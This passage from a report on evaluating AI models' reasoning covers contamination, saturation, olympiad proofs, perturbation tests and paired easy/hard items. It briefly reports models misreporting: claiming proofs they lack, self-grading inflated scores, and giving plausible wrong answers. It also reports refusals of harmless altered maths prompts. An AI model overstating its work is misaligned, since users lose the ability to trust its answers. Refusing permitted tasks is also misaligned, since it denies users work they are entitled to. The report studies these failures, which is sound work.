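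A private test can also lose its value without anyone reading the questions. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on a private set of 200 questions. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best of the ten will score a little over 84% on average. A developer that releases this version and announces its score will overstate the model's accuracy by about four points on average, and by more if it tests more versions. Balunovic and colleagues count this kind of selection as contamination. They also object that outsiders can't check results on a private test, and that its makers can give some companies more access than others.

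A broader study casts doubt on another supposed benefit of secrecy, which is that private tests stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks, 52 of them public and eight private, to find out which could still separate the best models. For each one, they calculated

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score)/(standard error of the difference)

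The index is 1 when the top five models tie and falls toward 0 as their scores spread out. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, a level Akhtar and colleagues call high. Public and private benchmarks showed no meaningful difference.

This result concerns saturation and provides little evidence about leaks. The top models also get similar scores when they have all learned the subject, and keeping the questions private would not prevent that. The study included only eight private benchmarks, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from privacy. The practical lesson is that a private test needs replacing about as often as a public one.

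Akhtar and colleagues found that large benchmarks were less saturated than small ones, but this is partly a result of their formula, which treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. If the best model scores 96% and the fifth-best 94%, the saturation index is 0.94 for a test of 200 questions and 0.55 for one of 20,000. Age was the other consistent factor in their combined analysis. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the trend on its own was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

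### Olympiad proofs

In early 2025, reasoning models matched top human contestants on exams such as AIME, which require only a final number. Olympiads test a stronger claim because contestants have to write full proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. Each model made four attempts at every problem. Two graders independently marked each proof out of seven, with partial credit, so a perfect total was 42. All the graders had been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one.

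Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 points, or about 25%. Seven of the 11 models the team eventually tested scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 proofs earned full marks. The best score, 12.6, came from a version of DeepSeek-R1 released two months later. The most common fault was a logical gap, often at a crucial step described as trivial.

These results refuted the claim that a model with a top contestant's score on AIME could do a top contestant's mathematics. They did not prove that the high AIME scores came from leaked answers, because the olympiad problems were not only new but also harder, and they required a different kind of answer.

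Four months later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. The IMO's president confirmed Google's score, and the official graders found most of the solutions easy to follow, according to Dawn (2025). OpenAI had three former IMO medallists grade its proofs. The president cautioned that the organisers couldn't verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped (Himalaya Times, 2025).

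Publicly available models did much worse on the same problems. MathArena had each model write 32 proofs per problem and pick its own best one through a knockout tournament. GPT-5 came first with 16 points, three short of a bronze medal, and each set of six proofs cost about $54. One grader estimated that scores would have been below 10% without the selection step. The July 2025 claim that "AI wins gold" was therefore true of special systems from two companies, but no model that customers could test had done so.

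| Contest | Model | Points out of 42 | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA, March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | Two human experts per proof |
| IMO, July 2025 | Google's Gemini system | 35 | IMO graders |
| IMO, July 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Three former medallists |
| IMO, July 2025 | GPT-5 | 16 | Two human experts per proof |
| USA, March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 40 | Three AI models |
| IMO, July 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers |
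| IMO, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | Blind grading for a software company |

The gap had closed by the following spring. GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad in MathArena's test, according to Enterprise DNA, a training company. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47%.

This time, a jury of three AI models graded the proofs, which makes the comparison with 2025 less reliable. When Petrov and colleagues tested AI graders on the 2025 proofs, o3-mini gave its own work 19.5 points, while human experts gave it 0.9. But lenient grading can't explain the whole rise, because the most lenient of the three AI graders in that trial gave no model more than 23.8 points, or 57%, and GPT-5.4 earned 40.

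At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) both announced perfect scores. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got one, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu said that it received the problems after the students had finished, worked within a time limit, allowed no human intervention, and left the grading to the organisers. Its model, dots-note-3.0, is the lightest in a family of three, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The problems seem to have been no easier than the previous year's, since the threshold for a gold medal fell from 35 points to 29.

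Cheap public models had caught up too. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model, scored 30 points in a run that cost 12 cents. Cline sells a coding tool and ran the test itself, and the score was only one point above the gold threshold, so another run might well miss gold. Still, no plausible grading error would explain the 14-point gap between this run and GPT-5's, which scored 16 points and cost $54.

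Models have also become less likely to claim proofs they don't have, though unevenly. In 2025, they almost always claimed to have solved the olympiad problem, whether or not their proof was correct. MathArena now tests for this with BrokenArXiv, which has models try to prove statements that a new paper has refuted. In 168 responses to the August 2026 set, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof. It called the statement false 77 times and said 91 times that it couldn't prove it. Gemini 4 Argon scored 54.2% in August and 39.8% in October, both below the 66.7% a model would get by always giving up, so its users still have to check its proofs.

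### Open problems

Even a new contest problem could leak, because somebody has already written down its solution. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, reduces this risk by using problems from their own unpublished work. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that First Proof's graders accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws, and that some answers were borderline, so the final scores are slightly uncertain. One model solved a problem with a method that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to try.

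An open problem has no known answer that could leak into the training data. The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A group of independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

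This kind of evidence avoids most of the problems with exam scores. There is no answer key that could be wrong, and no grader has to judge whether a step is convincing. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, but that is a far smaller task than reading the proof, which nobody could do anyway. When Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, it came to more than 250,000 pages, as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

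The proof shows how high Claude's ability peaks, at least when an expert works with it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. How much either would have achieved alone is unknown.

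Announcements of solved problems also leave out the number of failures, which is needed to calculate a success rate. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, a thousand attempts will produce at least one proof 63% of the time. A proof checker can pick out the successful attempt automatically, so the failures use only computing time. The proof would be as valid and impressive as one found on the first attempt, but someone who asked the model once would almost certainly not get a proof.

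To measure a success rate, testers have to fix the list of problems in advance and report every result. ArXivMath comes close to this for recently open problems. Of its 57 questions from August 2026, 25 had been stated as unknown before the source paper answered them. GPT-6.1 Sol missed about two of the 57 on average, so it must have answered at least about 23 of those 25. However, someone had just solved these questions, and the model had to give only the answer, without a proof.

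ArXivLean, MathArena's third set, does require proofs. In September 2026, it consisted of 53 new theorems, after a reviewer had removed any that would be unreasonably hard to prove in Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, proving 47.2% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that a future version could use open problems and let the model prove either the statement or its negation. Every success would then be a new mathematical result, and the set would also show how many problems the model had failed to solve.

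## Changing known questions and testing again

A perturbation test makes it easier to match old and new questions for difficulty, because it compares each altered question with its own original.

A model that solved the original question should also solve a version reworded to keep the same meaning, and its answer should change when an edit changes the correct answer. If it repeats the old answer after that second kind of edit, it has probably matched the question to the known original, because an ordinary mistake would seldom produce exactly that answer.

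Take the question "Ana owns 12 pens and buys 5 more. How many does she own now?", to which the answer is 17. The usual edits would change it like this:

| Edit | Altered question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| New name | Omar owns 12 pens and buys 5 more. | Still 17 |
| New numbers | Ana owns 14 pens and buys 9 more. | Now 23 |
| Irrelevant clause | Ana owns 12 pens, 3 of them blue, and buys 5 more. | Still 17 |
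| Reordered options | The option "17" moves from B to D. | Still 17, under a new letter |
| Replaced option | "None of the other answers" takes the place of "17". | Now "none of the other answers" |
| Changed condition | Ana owns 12 pens and borrows 5 more. | Now 12 |
| Equivalent restatement | Ana buys 5 pens to add to the 12 she owns. | Still 17 |

Changing the numbers in a known addition question changes the answer, but the solver still has to add. If the changed question uses the word "borrows", addition is the wrong method.

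### New names, new numbers and irrelevant clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known perturbation test, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. They replaced the names and numbers with blanks and set rules to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring whole numbers of people. They also kept the numbers about as large as the originals, so that harder arithmetic would not distort the result. Filling in each template 50 times gave them 50 tests of 100 questions, which they ran on 25 models.

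Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the altered ones. Changing names lowered scores less than changing numbers did. The drop from the original to the altered questions was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, and larger for small models such as Gemma 2 9B.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also took the spread of scores across the 50 tests as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. But any solver that makes occasional mistakes will show such a spread. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart.

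The advantage on the originals is harder to dismiss, because 21 of the 25 models did better on them than on the altered versions. If each model were equally likely to do better or worse on the originals, a count that high or higher would occur only about once in 2,200 tries. However, all 25 models took the same 100 originals, and those questions may have happened to be slightly easier than their altered versions. The models could therefore have done better on the originals without having memorised them.

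In a second experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause to the questions that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and the models still struggled when the prompt included solved examples with similar clauses. School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so people may also be tempted to use them. Testing people on the altered questions would show how much of the drop is specific to models.

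These results are now old, and *Putnam-AXIOM* has since applied the same idea to problems from the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) made 13 mechanical changes to the text of AIME problems and tested eight models. The leading models still did well, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts, and those refusals don't measure its mathematical ability. Open models did much worse, with average accuracy drops of up to 54%.

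### Counting the answers that change

Most perturbation tests report two average scores, one for the original questions and one for the altered versions. Because the questions come in pairs, a tester can learn more by counting how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

Suppose that a model answers 160 of 200 original items correctly, or 80%. After an edit that should make no difference, 30 items turn from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. The score falls to 136, or 68%, a net drop of 12 points. McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain this:

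statistic = (b − c)²/(b + c)

where b is the number of items that turned from right to wrong and c is the number that turned from wrong to right. Here the statistic is (30 − 6)²/(30 + 6) = 576/36 = 16. The 164 items whose result stayed the same drop out of the calculation. If the edit had no effect, the other 36 should split about evenly, and chance would produce a statistic above 3.84 only 5% of the time. A value of 16 would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

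If the tester had only the two averages and treated them as scores on unrelated tests, the probability of so large a gap would be about 0.6%. That is still significant but much weaker evidence. The averages also can't distinguish between these three cases:

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net drop | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 12 points | 24 |
| 30 | 6 | 12 points | 16 |
| 60 | 36 | 12 points | 6 |

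If editing the questions turns 24 right answers wrong and no wrong answers right, the tester can read those 24 answers to find out why. If 60 turn wrong and 36 turn right, the net loss is also 24, but nearly half the results have changed. The model's answers are then erratic, and its dependence on the original wording is only part of the problem.

Some answers change even when nobody edits the question. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) cites earlier work in which conclusions about mathematical reasoning depended on the random seed, the formatting and the hardware. A careful tester therefore runs the original questions twice. If six answers change from right to wrong between two identical runs, then about six of the 30 losses would probably have happened without the edit.

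Retesting only the questions that a model got right is also a mistake. A model with a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the wording, would on average solve 180 of 200 original questions. It would then fail the edited versions of 18 of those 180, which looks like a 10% loss caused by the edit. But it would also solve the edited versions of 18 of the 20 questions it had failed before. A tester who retested all 200 would see 18 losses and 18 gains, and conclude that the edit had no effect.

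For *MathAdv* (2026), a test of theorem proving, experts rewrote each problem in a mathematically equivalent form. The paper reports both losses (problems a model solved only in the original form) and gains (problems it solved only in the rewritten form). Most models had more losses than gains, and two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and Goedel-Prover-V2, had several losses and no gains. With numbers this small, an exact calculation is better than McNemar's formula, and it shows that a model with no gains needs at least six losses for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

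### Edits that defeat the familiar method

A model that has learned a method for one type of problem will pass a test with new numbers. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo et al., 2025) tests whether a model can detect when the method no longer applies. It uses two altered versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The simple edit kept the original method valid, while the hard edit made it fail with as little change to the text as possible. Both edits changed the answer. Twelve doctoral students wrote the edits, and a second person checked every answer.

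In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three are sitting next to each other. There are 120 ways to choose three people and ten ways to choose three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The second presenter therefore has to be in the middle, which is true for a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In about 30% of its wrong attempts, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

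All 18 models did worse on the hard edits than on the original questions. The strongest, o1-mini, scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% after simple edits and 78.5% after hard ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still useful because it helps separate possible causes of the drop.

MATH has a training part, which developers may use, and a test part, which they should leave out. Huang and colleagues took 164 of their problems from the training part and 115 from the test part, and reported the scores separately:

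| Model | Part of MATH | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Training | 93.9% | 93.3% | 79.3% |
| o1-mini | Test | 94.8% | 97.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Training | 45.1% | 35.4% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Test | 24.4% | 26.1% | 8.7% |
| MetaMath 13B | Training | 32.3% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| MetaMath 13B | Test | 5.2% | 7.8% | 7.0% |

After simple edits to the problems, MetaMath's score fell 25 points on the training part and rose slightly on the test part. Both parts received the same kind of edits, so added difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop. The model had evidently memorised many of the training problems. Llama 3.1 8B shows the same pattern to a lesser degree.

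The hard edits lowered o1-mini's score about as much on the test problems (17 points) as on the training problems (15 points). Having trained on the original problems therefore doesn't explain the drop, unless the test problems had leaked too. The model may have applied familiar methods where they don't work. The altered problems may also be harder, which Huang and colleagues accept, since they asked for edits that needed deeper mathematics. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) makes the same point about the hard set.

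Reading the wrong answers helps decide between these explanations. From 20 of o1-mini's errors, Huang and colleagues estimated that 40% came from following the original problem too closely. The rest were ordinary mistakes, such as missing a case or getting the algebra wrong. With only 20 errors, the true share could be between about 20% and 60%. Even so, a large part of the fall probably reflects difficulty.

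The small drops after simple edits are similarly uncertain. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 62.0%, a net loss of 14 problems. By McNemar's test, this is significant only if at most 50 answers switched between right and wrong, and we can't tell from the averages how many did.

Even a real drop in score after a simple edit doesn't show what the model had learned. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish memorisation, in which a model reproduces text it has seen and fails after small changes, from learned associations that survive rewording. A model that has learned such associations can pass a test with new names and still fail when a condition changes. To check whether it failed because its method was narrow or because the edited problem was harder, a tester could add a control, an unfamiliar problem that needs the same mathematics as the edited one. If the model solves the control but not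 the edited problem, the familiar wording caused the failure.

Another solution is to make the altered question easier than the original. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, generally aiming to make the answer as trivial as possible. A similar change to the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river would be to leave the farmer with only the goat. The eleven models tested, all released by May 2025, were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the variants, often because they repeated the stock solution. When a variant is simpler than the original, added difficulty can't explain that failure.

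*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues) uses the same approach with primary-school problems. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses it with variations of a short puzzle about a girl called Alice.

An edit can also make a problem unsolvable. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, gave two small open models competition problems with an added premise that contradicted the rest. The right response is to point out the contradiction. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B never did so in 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the original problem's answer. The other model, Qwen3.5-4B, reached its output limit on 79% of attempts without declining to answer.

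Contradictions also lowered accuracy the most in a sample of olympiad problems that Ishraq and colleagues analysed. Across eight systems, adding a contradiction lowered accuracy by at least 25 points in 43% of cases, while surface changes rarely did. Only seven problems qualified for this analysis, so the percentages are rough, but the result fits the other experiments, which also show that surface edits now matter less than edits to the conditions.

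The newest models still make this mistake occasionally. Kelly and colleagues found that 8% of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam* came from solving the well-known version of a question or accepting a false premise. These made up about 440 of the 58,752 attempts by 18 models. Most of the exam tests other things, such as counting objects in pictures, so these figures don't show how often models fail on altered questions.

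Kelly and colleagues wrote every original question on the exam themselves and then made variants of each one. Here, by contrast, models failed the originals and the variants at similar rates, as one would expect if models do better on originals only when they have seen them, or problems much like them, before.

### The same statement in other words

An equivalent restatement of a question changes neither the answer nor the method for reaching it. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) took 103 theorems from a library of mathematics that the proof checker Lean has verified. GPT-4o restated each theorem in up to eight ways, for example by turning √x ≥ 0 into 0 ≤ √x, or by replacing "prime" with a definition of a prime number. Nine models had to classify each statement as true or false.

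To prevent differences in difficulty from affecting the comparison, Thomas and Thomas looked at theorems that all nine models had judged correctly in the original wording. There were 43 of these in their first set of 50. For each model, they calculated

inconsistency rate = (theorems with at least one failed restatement)/(theorems judged correctly in the original wording)

DeepSeek V3 failed on two of the 43 theorems (4.7%), and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, failed on 18 (41.9%).

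This measure counts only losses, and a theorem counts as lost if the model fails any one of about six restatements. A model that failed each restatement at random 2% of the time would have a rate of about 11%. Thomas and Thomas therefore repeated the test with eight attempts at every statement for the models that allow it. On 35.4% of the theorems it knew, Haiku failed at least one restatement in six or more of the eight attempts. Including occasional failures raised its rate only to 37.5%, so nearly all its failures were repeatable. Most of the other models had rates too close together to rank.

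Every theorem in the set is true, so a model that always answered "true" would get a perfect score. As a control, Thomas and Thomas made false versions of 50 theorems by changing one small thing in each, such as dropping a condition. Rewording led Haiku to reject true statements more often than to accept false ones. It rejected at least one rewording of 39.6% of the true statements it had accepted, and accepted at least one rewording of 14.6% of the false statements it had rejected.

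Models without a separate reasoning stage were limited to 20 tokens of output, so they had to answer at once. This resembles the setting of the Zero-CoT Probe and may exaggerate the failures that a user would see. But DeepSeek-R1 had room to reason and still had a rate of 18.4%, so more reasoning does not completely fix the problem.

A bigger risk is that the restatement is wrong. GPT-4o sometimes replaced a one-way claim with "if and only if", which adds a second claim that may be false. In an audit of 15 restatements of this type, seven were faulty. Removing them cut the failure rate for this type from 22% to about 11%, so faulty restatements accounted for about half of the original rate.

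Thomas and Thomas found such errors by looking for restatements that at least six of the nine models got wrong after answering the original correctly. They applied a similar rule to *MathCheck*, an existing benchmark, and found four faulty rewordings in 129 groups. Removing these dropped GPT-4o from second to fourth among four models, because it had been giving the expected answers to broken questions. As with Land and Bikel's audits, a person still has to review the flagged items.

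Models fail on logic problems to a similar degree. *LGMT* (2026) altered problems from three logic benchmarks in ways that have a predictable effect on the answer, and found that six models violated the expected relation between the original and altered answers in 21% to 29% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best. Renaming symbols and rewriting the conclusion caused about twice as many violations as rearranging the premises. When a problem counted as correct only if the model also answered its equivalent versions correctly, accuracy fell from 65–74% to 52–61%. Some of that drop is expected, because any model that makes random errors will get a whole group of questions right less often than a single question.

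Some testers search for a version of a question that a model gets wrong. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, by Hou, Xiao and colleagues, describes a program that keeps rewriting a problem until the model fails, while checking that the meaning stays the same. *JaggedBench* (2026) also automates the search for weaknesses, and Kelly and colleagues list it among the studies that alter competition mathematics. Such searches are good at finding faults but don't measure how often they occur. Even a model that is right on 99% of harmless rewrites has a 39% chance of failing at least one of 50.

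The search may also be finding harder questions. *LPDS* (2026) compared versions of a problem found by a search with versions drawn at random from the same template, and every model made more errors on those found by the search. Two versions can share the same logic but differ in difficulty, just as 67 × 83 is harder than 20 × 30. To estimate reliability fairly, the tester should draw the edits at random and fix their number in advance.

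### Altered versions of expert exams

Testers can change a multiple-choice exam without changing the wording of its questions. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which reordering the options on MMLU moved models by up to eight places in the rankings. A small change in score can move a model several places when many models score nearly the same, so this result undermines the ranking more than it undermines any claim about expertise.

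Replacing the correct option is a more demanding test. In 2025, medical researchers replaced the correct option in exam questions with "none of the other answers". A model that has only learned to associate a set of symptoms with a familiar answer can no longer pick that answer and may choose a wrong one.

But the edit also makes the question harder, because a doctor who could have recognised the right diagnosis now has to reject every other option. Someone who rejects each of three wrong options 95% of the time, independently, will reject all three only 86% of the time. A fall of that size in a model's score would be weak evidence that it had memorised answers. Testing doctors on both versions would provide the right comparison, because only a fall larger than theirs points to a problem specific to the model.

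Memory and knowledge can also help with hard questions that are supposed to test reasoning. Khouja, Yang and colleagues tried to limit this in *LingOly-TOO*, a benchmark of 1,203 difficult linguistic reasoning questions, by altering the questions so that memory and knowledge would be of little use.

*Position* (2025) describes an early test with reworded GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 mini did the rewording, and the researchers checked that the new versions were clear and had lost no relevant information. Both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were noticeably sensitive to the wording. But both models got most of the original questions wrong, and they lack the reasoning stage of today's leading models, so the result doesn't show how a model that scores in the nineties would do.

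Gemini 3.1 Pro would have to get a net 28 more questions wrong on an edited GPQA Diamond to fall to the experts' level, assuming the experts' score stayed the same. Its 95.45% on the original is 189 correct answers out of 198, and the experts' 81.3% is 161. If its score fell only as much as the strongest models' scores did on simple edits to MATH, it would still be far ahead. A drop as large as o1-mini's on the hard edits, about 16 percentage points, would remove the lead, but experts would probably also score lower on such questions.

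## Pairing a hard question with a simpler one on the same skill

A score that survives altered questions still doesn't show that a model has the simpler skills a hard question seems to presuppose. Paired items test this directly, because the tester can count how often a model passes the hard item and fails the simple one. The usual measure is hard-to-easy consistency:

consistency = P(simple correct | hard correct)

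Suppose a model solves the hard question in 60 of 100 pairs and also solves the simpler one in 54 of those 60. Its consistency is 54/60, or 90%.

The other six pairs may reflect random slips rather than gaps in skill. A model that slips on one simple item in ten would miss six of 60 on average, even if it had every skill involved. The tester should run the six simple items again, perhaps ten times each. A model that slipped will get nearly all the repeats right, while one that can't do the task will keep failing. The hard items need repeating too, because some of the 60 successes may be luck. If the hard items are multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that can solve 47 and guesses on the rest will also score about 60. To estimate how common gaps are, the tester has to repeat all 60 pairs, since a lucky success on a simple item can hide a gap.

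The 40 pairs in which the model failed the hard item also matter. If it solved the simple item in 36 of them, its success rate on simple items was 90% whether or not it solved the hard one, so the hard item's result didn't help predict the simple one's. If it solved the simple item in only 20, its success rate on simple items was 50% when it failed the hard item and 90% when it solved it.

### ConsisEval

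Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, built the first benchmark for this purpose, ConsisEval. It has 732 pairs in mathematics, programming and following instructions. The simple items come from public benchmarks, such as three-step GSM8K problems. GPT-4 wrote harder versions of each, and human annotators picked the best one and corrected it. The hard item had to require all the steps or knowledge needed for the simple one, and more. In one pair, the simple question is how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the hard question is how many windows there are if each bedroom has two.

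Yang and colleagues sampled several answers to each question to estimate the model's chance of getting it right, and then calculated

consistency = sum of P(simple correct) × P(hard correct) / sum of P(hard correct)

with both sums taken over all the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average, 92.2%, and the weakest of the 19 models, Baichuan2-7B, had 51.0%. These models all date from 2024 or earlier.

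| GPT-4 Turbo | Hard items | Simple items | Simple items, given success on the hard one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 80.8% | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| Following instructions | 74.4% | 84.2% | 91.8% |
| Mathematics | 92.8% | 96.2% | 96.8% |

In mathematics, solving the hard item raised GPT-4 Turbo's chance of solving the simple one by only 0.6 points. Its consistency was high mainly because it solved nearly all the simple items. Yang and colleagues therefore also compared each model with hypothetical models that had the same accuracy but the lowest and highest possible consistency. On programming, GPT-4 Turbo was about a third of the way up this range. Llama2-70B-Chat's consistency was only 74.7%, but that was about four fifths of the way up its own range, so the weaker model failed more often, but its failures followed the order of difficulty more closely, given its accuracy.

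The formula does not distinguish careless slips from gaps in skill. The mistakes Yang and colleagues describe look more like slips. GPT-4 used Thursday's dancing time after correctly working out that it needed Tuesday's, and in another problem it started counting from day 1 instead of day 0. The simple items were also public, while the hard ones were new, so a model that had seen the simple items in training would look more consistent than it was.

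No humans took ConsisEval for comparison. Yang and colleagues put human consistency at 100% in theory, excluding careless mistakes, but the models' scores include such mistakes. Nobody seems to have published a rerun on models from 2025 or 2026, so the available percentages describe older models.

### Reliability and human difficulty

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues asked, without using pairs, whether there was any level of difficulty, as people see it, at which a model could be trusted not to err. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They used volunteers' expectations to score difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of people likely to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored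 35, for example, and unscrambling "efe" scored 18. They gave the models each question in 15 different wordings.

Models did worse on items that people expected to be harder, but almost none had a range of easy items that it answered without errors. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy, even at the lowest difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on items of medium and high difficulty and showed no clear improvement on easy ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

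The newer models also declined fewer questions and gave fewer unusable replies, but they gave plausible wrong answers more often. In a second experiment, people often accepted such answers as correct. They reliably caught errors only in easy additions and many of the anagrams, where checking takes little effort.

This design shows that a model can fail easy questions while answering hard ones, but it can't show that both required the same skill. For example, someone may know the largest city near Toronto but not the largest near Altea, in Spain. The addition and anagram tasks come closer to a paired test, since a long sum uses the same operations as a short one. Zhou and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which would probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes.

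### Hard puzzles with trivial twins

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) presents the closest thing to a newer paired test, a dataset called *Unpuzzles*. It contains 97 well-known puzzles, each paired with a version made trivial by a small edit. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The solver has to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some ingenuity. The trivial version starts with 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, which can pair off and all turn maroon.

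OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6% of the puzzles and 74.2% of the trivial versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 93.8% and 62.9%. Malek and colleagues don't report how often a model solved both versions of the same puzzle, but the totals can be used to calculate a range. o3 solved 85 puzzles and 72 trivial versions. If all 72 belonged to puzzles it had solved, it solved the trivial versions of 85% of those puzzles (72/85). If it solved the trivial versions of all 12 puzzles it had failed, the share was 71% (60/85). The same calculation gives a range of 60% to 67% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

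Earlier tests had shown models giving the original puzzle's standard solution to an altered version. As a control, Malek and colleagues moved 64 of the trivial puzzles into a new setting with the same logic. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever supporters of two different teams meet.

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
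|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

Every model did better in the new setting, so resemblance to the famous puzzle caused some of the failures. But o1 still missed 41% of the trivial questions when nothing in the wording recalled the original, so the resemblance didn't cause all of them. Either o1 lacked some of the simple skills or the questions were less obvious than their writers thought, and it is hard to say which without a human baseline. The models also answered each question only once, so some of the failures may be one-off mistakes.

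### Potemkin understanding

Another kind of pair combines defining a concept with using it. Most people who can explain what a haiku is can also recognise one, and examiners rely on this when they ask for definitions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues examined whether the same inference works for models in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They call a set of questions a "keystone" if nobody who misunderstands the concept could answer all of them correctly.

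More exactly, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. A set of examples S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might hold,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

and no smaller set would do. Short exams work for people because human misunderstandings are few and regular. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, they can pass the keystone questions and still hold a wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

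"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, the newest from January 2025, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, generate new examples under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme where they should.

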